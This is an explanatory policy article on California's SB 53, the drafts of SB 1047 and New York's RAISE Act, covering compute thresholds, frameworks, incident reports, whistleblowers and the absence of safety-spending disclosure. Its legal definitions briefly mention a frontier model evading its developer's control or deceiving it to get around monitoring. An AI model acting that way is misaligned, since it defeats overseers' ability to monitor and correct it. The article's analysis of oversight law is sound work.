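# What California and New York Frontier AI Laws Require Developers to Disclose, and Why Safety Spending Is Not Included

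## What do these laws cover, and what would it mean to disclose safety spending?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws about the AI models that take the most computing power to build. They require the companies that develop those models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, summarize their test results, and report serious incidents to the state. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law's list of required contents includes how much a company spends on safety, how many people work on it, or how much computing power they get.

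### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California acted first, partly because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and many of the large developers were in the state. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* gave another reason: a state with 14.5% of US economic output could achieve by itself much of what a national standard would.

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, prompted that article. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow a safety protocol and held them liable for some failures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, later state bills put less weight on liability and more on transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

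An expert working group then published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report offered principles for lawmakers without supporting or opposing any bill. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, cites the group's work with approval in its opening findings. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's law existed, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The RAISE Act's chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the December text and replaced it with one whose definitions match California's almost word for word. The amendment became law in March 2026.

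New York's financial regulator has since set up an office called DIGIT to run the law. DIGIT has opened registration for the largest developers, who must sign up by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. The federal government has actively opposed such state regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

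### Which models, and which companies

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations to train. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 such chips running together without a pause would take about 116 days.

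The 10^26 threshold is older than either law. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), federal Executive Order 14110 had already used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The paper argues that training compute is a useful measure because it tracks a model's capabilities, and therefore its risks.

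Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the computing power used to train a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. New York copied this rule. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

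An invented company shows how the tests combine. Harrow trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and earns $700 million a year. It is under the compute line, so neither law reaches it, whatever its revenue. Harrow then puts the same model through a long course of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that takes another 3 × 10^25 operations. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, and Harrow has become a large frontier developer without starting a new model. Changing the facts changes the answer:

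| What is different about Harrow | Its status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It earned $200 million last year | Frontier developer, but not large | It must still report critical incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model |
| It earned $200 million, and its parent company $20 billion | Large frontier developer | Affiliates' revenue counts |
| Its revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 | Large from January 2028 | The test looks at the preceding calendar year |
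| It has only begun a run that it intends to take past 10^26 | Frontier developer already | Starting the training is enough |
| It spends 10^23 operations adapting another firm's 2 × 10^26 model | Probably not a frontier developer | The definition turns on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use |

The last row is an interpretation of the wording, and a regulator or court could disagree. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

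A disclosure in early December 2026 made it less clear how much of the frontier the 10^26-operation threshold covers. Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A comment on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the statutory counting rule would not put those models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it.

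One model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. But Anthropic must publish a report at release only for frontier models, and a Claude model below that threshold is not one, however capable it may be. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. This could happen because, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, training a model to reason at length probably adds more capability per operation than the first stage of training does.

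### What counts as a catastrophe

These laws address a narrow range of risks. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also doesn't cover harm that builds up over many small events, such as lost jobs or damage to users' mental health.

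A critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state, is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

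As the first item is worded, stealing a leading model's weights would not meet the definition until someone had been hurt.

### Inputs, procedures and results

Suppose Harrow worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could disclose that it devotes 12 people and $9 million a year to the problem. It could describe its procedure, in which outside biologists test every new model before release and a score above a set level triggers extra safeguards. Or it could publish the score. The staff and money are inputs, the testing routine is a procedure, and the score is a result. A law can require disclosure of any of these without the others.

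SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to disclose procedures. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it reviews its safeguards and how it secures its unreleased models. Developers disclose results in incident reports and in a transparency report published with each new frontier model, which summarizes what the risk assessments found. The transparency report must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This is the closest the laws come to requiring disclosure of inputs, but a developer could comply without giving a figure for hours or fees.

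Training compute and revenue determine who has to comply with both laws, so a developer has to know roughly how many operations went into training its model. Yet the required contents of the transparency report do not include even that number.

### Money, staff and computing power

Resource disclosure would mean a duty to report some or all of three figures, either as amounts or as shares of the company's total.

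A safety budget is the money a developer spends on safety over a period, including salaries, chips, and contracts with outside testers. Safety headcount is the number of people who do the work. It depends heavily on how one counts an engineer who spends one day a week on safety, so it is usually measured in full-time equivalents, with five such engineers counting as one. Safety compute is the computing power used for safety research and testing. Each figure also depends on what "safety" covers. A team that protects children from a chatbot does not count under the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, but may well count under a company's own definition. If companies use their own definitions, their figures may describe different things.

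Safety compute differs from the training compute behind the 10^26 threshold, which is added up over one model's history, because it accrues across a whole company over a period such as a week or a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* divides a developer's use into research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers), and safety work can fall under any of the three. Testing a new way to detect deception is research, teaching a model to refuse malicious requests is part of its training and so counts toward the 10^26, and running a second model to screen users' questions for danger is inference.

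Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the figure voluntarily. It covers only one week and is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used for its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Counting both would produce a higher estimate from the same week's records.

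An outsider also can't convert the percentage into dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Taking 6% of that would give about $600 million, but this calculation is invalid because the 6% is a share of only one part of the $10 billion.

A fuller disclosure might resemble the two mock-ups in Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which divide all of a company's compute by purpose. Research to make models more capable takes 66% in one mock-up and 20% in the other, which is set in an industry that has agreed to slow down. Serving customers takes 51% in the slowdown mock-up. The underlying records are in chip-hours, which need weighting before anyone adds them up because a new chip does far more work per hour than an old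 one.

### What the figures could tell an outsider

One reason to publish such numbers is that the public can see little of what AI developers do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 document behind the 6% figure, argues that outsiders need better information to decide how fast AI should advance. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that it included compute because the way a developer divides it shows where its effort is going, and because it is among the inputs easiest for outsiders to verify. Written procedures are harder to judge, because two companies could publish nearly identical descriptions of their testing even if one has 100 people doing it and the other has four.

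Without official figures, people rely on proxies. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, another LessWrong post, sorts the companies' publications into safety and other work, and finds that Anthropic's safety share has fallen steadily. The post acknowledges that the safety share of Anthropic's actual research may not have changed, since the capabilities side of the company may have started publishing more. A staffing or compute figure would help show whether it has.

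Such a disclosure would still leave much unknown, though. Safety research generally needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家, which attributes the point to Anthropic, so a company could devote a low share of its compute to safety and still be making a large and serious effort. The share also depends on total compute. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year, the rate Josh You reports for Anthropic's spending, and its safety compute doubles, the safety share falls by half even though safety researchers have twice as much compute. Figures for money or compute also don't measure the quality of the work, since Harrow's $9 million might pay for a decisive test or a useless one.

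Labeling is another problem. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that has to report a safety share has an obvious motive to count such work as safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes a required minimum share for safety compute, tries to avoid this problem by requiring the company to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and outputs that its safety compute produced. The company would then have little reason to use that compute for commercially valuable work, and auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety.

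## What did the drafts of California's SB 1047 ask developers to report?

SB 1047 would have required more reporting than the California law that eventually passed. Its early versions required certifications under penalty of perjury, and its final version required a yearly compliance statement and a yearly outside audit. None of the texts described here, from February, April, May, June and September 2024, required developers to report their safety budget, headcount or compute. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists 12 versions, from the one Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February to the enrolled bill of 3 September that went to the governor.

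### The February bill

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that could be expected to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have or come close to having a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

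A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The bill also offered a shortcut that let a developer make the determination if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities.

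A developer that could not make the determination had to write a safety and security protocol and send the Division a copy. The protocol had to identify tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to describe when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to put senior personnel in charge of carrying out the protocol and describe in it how it would meet that requirement. The Division might have learned who was responsible for safety, but the developer did not have to state how many people worked under them or what they could spend.

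Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a certification of compliance. It covered the model's actual or possible hazardous capabilities, the test results, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. The developer also had to supply any other information the Division considered "useful to accomplishing the purposes of this subdivision".

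That clause is the closest the February bill came to resource disclosure. The Division could have tried to use it, without a new law, to ask how many people were working on a protocol. A developer could have replied that the subdivision was about certifying compliance and that the company's payroll was irrelevant. Even if the Division had won that argument, the bill required it to publish only summarized findings from the certifications, so the public might never have seen an individual company's figure.

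### Changes in April and June

The 8 April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the determination but protected developers that made honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

Eight days later, the California Legislature's 16 April text changed the determination to an optional "limited duty exemption". It also required the yearly certification to be made under penalty of perjury. Developers had to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

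An amendment on 5 June limited the bill to models whose training compute would have cost more than $100 million. The amended version would also have made some developers reveal roughly how much compute they had used for training. If someone fine-tuned another company's model with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative. Because applying this rule requires some knowledge of the original figure, a developer that let others fine-tune its model had to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded 25%.

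If Harrow, the invented company from the previous section, had trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and let customers fine-tune it, the fine-tuning threshold would have been 25% of that, or 2.75 × 10^25 operations. A customer who knew the threshold could have multiplied it by four to get Harrow's total. But that total covers only training compute, and the information would have gone to other developers, not to the state or the public. Later in June, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations replaced the percentage, so customers no longer needed to know the original model's training compute.

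The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out several changes, including the fixed threshold. The committee also abolished the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exemption was a catch-22, since a developer had to judge a model before training it but needed to train it to test it. The committee itself objected that a bill built on the idea that very large models are inherently risky should not fully exempt some of them.

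The committee also made outside audits mandatory. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it used or released a covered model. The analysis called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. A month later, the law firm Orrick (2024) described the compliance obligations as substantial.

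### What the August amendments removed

Wiener announced the last big set of changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin explains them from the supporters' side in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders had worried about excessive institutional overhead. It gave the division's main remaining tasks, including updating the compute threshold and writing rules for auditors, to the existing Government Operations Agency. It also removed the penalty of perjury to avoid creating new criminal liability, and replaced certifications of compliance with statements of compliance, which developers would send to the Attorney General.

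Developers also no longer had to specify their tests before training. Instead, they would record the tests and results before deployment. Calvin explains that testing is often iterative, so a company may not know in advance which tests it will need.

Wiener also dropped a requirement to publish prices after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. Since February, the bill had required anyone selling access to a covered model or to a large computing cluster to post a uniform price schedule. The schedule was the only item in these drafts that would have made companies publish dollar amounts, but those amounts were the prices customers paid and would not have shown what the company spent on safety.

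The amendments made more information public in one respect. Before them, the bill would have required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the Division. The amended bill removed the Division and would have required developers to publish redacted copies and give the Attorney General the full documents on request.

None of the changes Calvin lists removed a duty to report safety resources, but the enrolled bill no longer contains the clause on "other information". The Government Operations Agency could still have issued guidance with more specific requirements, but developers would only have had to consider it. The agency's rules for auditors would have been binding, and might have been another way to raise staffing.

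### What the final bill would have required

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. To illustrate its reporting duties, suppose the bill had become law and Harrow started training a covered model in early 2026 and released it on 1 June.

Before training, Harrow would have had to publish its protocol, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm (the final bill's term for disasters like those on the February list). It would have had to keep its test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. They would have had to be detailed enough for a third party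 to repeat the tests, but Harrow would not have had to publish them.

Harrow would have had to send the Attorney General its first statement of compliance by 1 July, 30 days after release, and another each year after that. The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the statement to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The statement also had to describe how the signing officer had checked the company's compliance, including what the officer had read and which outsiders had helped.

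Harrow would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, because the final bill moved the start of audits up from 2028 to 2026. The auditor's report had to assess the company's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. The bill did not require the auditor to ask whether the person in charge had enough staff and money to do the job, though a good auditor might well have asked. Nor did it require staffing or spending figures in the report, and Harrow could have redacted any figure that was a trade secret from the published copy.

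Developers had to report incidents within 72 hours, a deadline unchanged since February. The final definition covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt. From such a report, the state would learn that a safeguard had failed, but not how much the developer had been spending on it.

### Training costs and cluster records

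Money and compute appear in SB 1047 mainly in the test for which models it covered and in the records cluster operators had to keep.

From June, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the 10^26-operation threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. The developer assessed the cost at average cloud prices. The final bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

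Harrow's model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, or about 31 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If the average cloud price was $2 an hour when training started, the compute would have cost about $61 million, too little for the bill to cover the model. At $4 an hour, it would have cost about $122 million, and the bill would have covered the model. Harrow would have made this estimate itself, and the bill did not require the company to publish it or send it to the state. An outsider who saw Harrow file a compliance statement could infer that the model was over both limits, but not by how much.

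Even the exact figure would not have shown Harrow's safety spending. The $122 million is a notional market price for the chips used to train one model. It leaves out salaries, outside testers and research that never went into that model. It would include some safety training, but not as a separate amount.

The final bill used the same compute cost to cap penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The cap was 10% of that cost for a first violation, or about $12 million for Harrow, and 30% for later ones. A lawsuit might therefore have revealed the training cost. The February version based penalties on the cost of developing the model "excluding labor cost", so safety staff salaries would not have counted either.

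The other set of records concerned computing clusters, groups of linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and log the internet addresses and times of access. The operator had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.

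These are "know your customer" records, like those a bank keeps. They might show that Harrow rented a cluster in March and paid from a certain account. They would not show how Harrow divided the rented time between testing for dangerous capabilities and making the model more capable. A developer that trained on its own chips might have left no such record, because the duty applied only when an operator had a customer. This is a reading of the wording, which no court ever interpreted.

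### The result, version by version

The table lists the main documents that each version required from a developer. All of these versions also required incident reports within 72 hours.

| Version (2024) | Main documents | Recipient | Duty to report safety budget, headcount or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Safety determination, or a protocol and yearly certification | Frontier Model Division | None |
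| 8 April | The same, with 30 days to report an honest error | Frontier Model Division | None |
| 16 April | Optional exemption, or a protocol and yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Frontier Model Division | None |
| 16 May | Much the same as 16 April | Frontier Model Division | None |
| 5 June | Much the same, plus information for those fine-tuning the model | Frontier Model Division; other developers | None |
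| 20 June | Protocol and yearly certification for every covered model; audit certificate from 2028 | Frontier Model Division | None in the committee's summary |
| 3 September | Redacted protocol, yearly statement, yearly audit from 2026 | Attorney General and, for the protocol and audit, the public | None |

The answer for the 20 June version comes from the committee's list of duties, which is less conclusive than the wording of the bill. The table also omits five of LegiScan's 12 versions (20 March, 30 April, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August). One of them could have included a resource duty only if legislators had added it and then deleted it within weeks. That is especially unlikely for the summer versions, because Calvin's account of the August changes mentions no such duty among the additions or removals.

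### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. The firm's brief account mentions no objection to the protocols, statements, audits or incident reports the bill required of developers. The bill he vetoed did not require resource disclosure, so that can't have been among the provisions he rejected.

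After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the working group whose report preceded SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

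## What does California's SB 53 require developers to publish and report?

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's requirements to publish a safety document and report incidents, but drops its yearly compliance statement and yearly audit. It adds a public report for each new model and confidential summaries to the state about models that a company uses internally. None of these documents has to state what resources a company devotes to safety. The safety document must describe "internal governance practices", but the company decides how much detail to give.

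### The framework's ten subjects

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Subdivision (a) of Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects, and the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what the wording leaves open.

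| Subject | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds lie, and whether to have several tiers |
| 3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews them, and what counts as adequate |
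| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to hire, for how long and at what price |
| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report | What triggers an update, and how large a change matters |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | How much protection to buy |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to monitor, and how fast to respond |
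| 9. Internal governance to ensure that all this happens | Roles, reporting lines and staffing |
| 10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How to test, and how often |

The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of room. In its analysis of the September 2025 text, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Harrow, the invented company from the earlier sections, could address the fifth subject, though thinly, by writing that it decides case by case whether to bring in outside testers. The law sets no minimum level of detail, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California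 still has to make.

But the law does require a company to keep the commitments in its framework, which probably affects what a cautious lawyer would let it write. Suppose Harrow's framework says that 12 full-time staff will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If four of them leave and Harrow releases a new model without replacing them, it has violated its framework and therefore the law. If the framework says only that "a suitably qualified team" will run the tests, Harrow may still be complying after the same four people leave.

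Each large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, if Harrow raises the test score that triggers extra safeguards, and does so on 1 March, it has until 31 March to publish both, so the public may learn of the change after it takes effect. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be. The duty covers only changes to the framework document, so Harrow could halve its testing team without publishing anything, as long as the framework never mentioned the team's size and still described what the company does.

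### A public report with each new model

The transparency report has two tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven basic items when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one:

- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
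- any general restrictions on use.

None of these has much to do with catastrophic risk. If Harrow had earned $200 million last year, it could stop there.

Because Harrow has revenue of $700 million, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The law requires only summaries, so Harrow does not have to publish the underlying test records. It can publish all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies already tend to release with a new model. The California Legislature added that companies are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

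These requirements depend on the meaning of "deploy", which covers letting anyone outside the company use, copy, change or build on a model. Giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or test the model does not count. So a company could let thousands of its own engineers and software agents use a finished, very capable model for months without owing the public a transparency report. The law covers this internal use through a separate document that the public does not see.

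### Reports that go to the state

A large frontier developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", a developer that does no assessment in a quarter may have nothing to send. This gap is somewhat limited because the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and must then follow that framework.

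OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise gives the public access to state documents. A company could report in a summary that it had doubled the number of people watching its internal models, but the law does not require this, and outsiders would have no right to read the summary.

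Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. One example is losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES only has to review reports from developers. The public records exemption covers incident reports too. OES can share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing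 the risks to trade secrets and security.

### Who inside the company has to know

The full text of the framework's ninth subject is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." SB 53 does not define governance practices or require a safety committee, a named officer, a role for the board, or a safety team independent of the people who sell the product. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to put senior personnel in charge of their protocols.

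Under this heading, Harrow could therefore write that a committee chaired by its chief scientist must approve every release, can delay one, and reports to the board twice a year, or it could write only that management oversees the framework. The second description is open to challenge because it hardly explains how anything would "ensure implementation", and the Attorney General might argue that one overworked manager can do little to ensure it. That argument would concern whether the description is adequate and would not create a duty to publish how many people work for the manager.

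SB 53 is more specific about complaints from staff. A large frontier developer must run a reasonable internal process for "covered employees" to report concerns anonymously. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response.

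At least once a quarter, the company must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If a disclosure accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The requirement covers only what employees report through the channel, so it provides much less than a quarterly safety report to the board would, and directors may hear nothing if no one uses the channel.

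A resource problem could still reach the directors this way. Suppose a tester at Harrow reports that the biological weapons team has shrunk from 12 people to four and can no longer run the tests that the framework promises. Because the tester is alleging a violation, Harrow has to investigate the report and show it to the directors within the quarter. A complaint that the safety budget is too small, with no alleged violation or specific danger, would probably not qualify. A qualifying complaint would still stay inside the company unless the tester also took it to the Attorney General. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymized, aggregated report on such disclosures each year.

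The whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who notices something alarming while working to make the model faster is probably not covered, and neither is a contractor. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, traces this narrowing to late amendments. The state's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation of law, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers may be common in a field with so few rules.

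The statute gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

### Enforcement

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For Harrow, $1 million is about 0.14% of a year's revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it's unclear whether a company that skips four promised tests on one model has committed one violation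 or four.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller developers must publish the basic report and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

SB 53's rule on false statements could apply to what developers choose to say about safety spending. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Harrow does not have to disclose how many people work on catastrophic risk. But if it says that 100 do, and the true number is 12, the Attorney General could argue that it has made a false statement about how it manages the risk. A vaguer claim, such as "we invest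 heavily in safety", would be much harder to prove false.

Companies may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers would therefore usually know that a framework had been redacted, but they would see no sign that Harrow had left out a staffing figure, because the law does not require one.

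ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism seems right about frameworks. An outsider can compare a published report with a published promise, but only someone inside the company or an investigator with a subpoena can check a promise about what happens there.

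### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency requirements in July 2025, three weeks after the governor's working group published its report. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described them as codifying commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily.

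The July text of SB 53 was stricter than the final law. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed tightening it further with yearly outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent incidents. The committee also proposed exempting companies with less than $100 million in revenue. Amendments in early September cut back nearly every part of the bill.

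| Topic | July 2025, with the committee's changes | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full set of duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol, "in specific detail" | Framework describing how the company "approaches" ten subjects |
| Outside testers | Time and extent of access before release, independence, and limits on what they could test or disclose | Summary of the extent of their involvement |
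| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Reasons for the decision and how the company reached it | No separate item |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public, with redactions | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |

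The July version of the bill left the penalty amount blank. A later version set the maximum at $10 million, and the September amendments cut it to $1 million. Those amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers, added the good-faith exception for false statements, and barred cities and counties from regulating the same risks.

The committee wrote in September that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further changes. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

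The cuts to the bill did not remove any duty to disclose budgets, staff numbers or safety compute from the July text. The committee listed no such duty in July, and its September list of what the bill had lost contains none either. The closest thing removed was a requirement that companies publish how long outside testers had with a model before release. Readers could have used this to compare companies, since three days of access is a very different effort from three months, but it would not have shown how many testers there were or what the company paid them.

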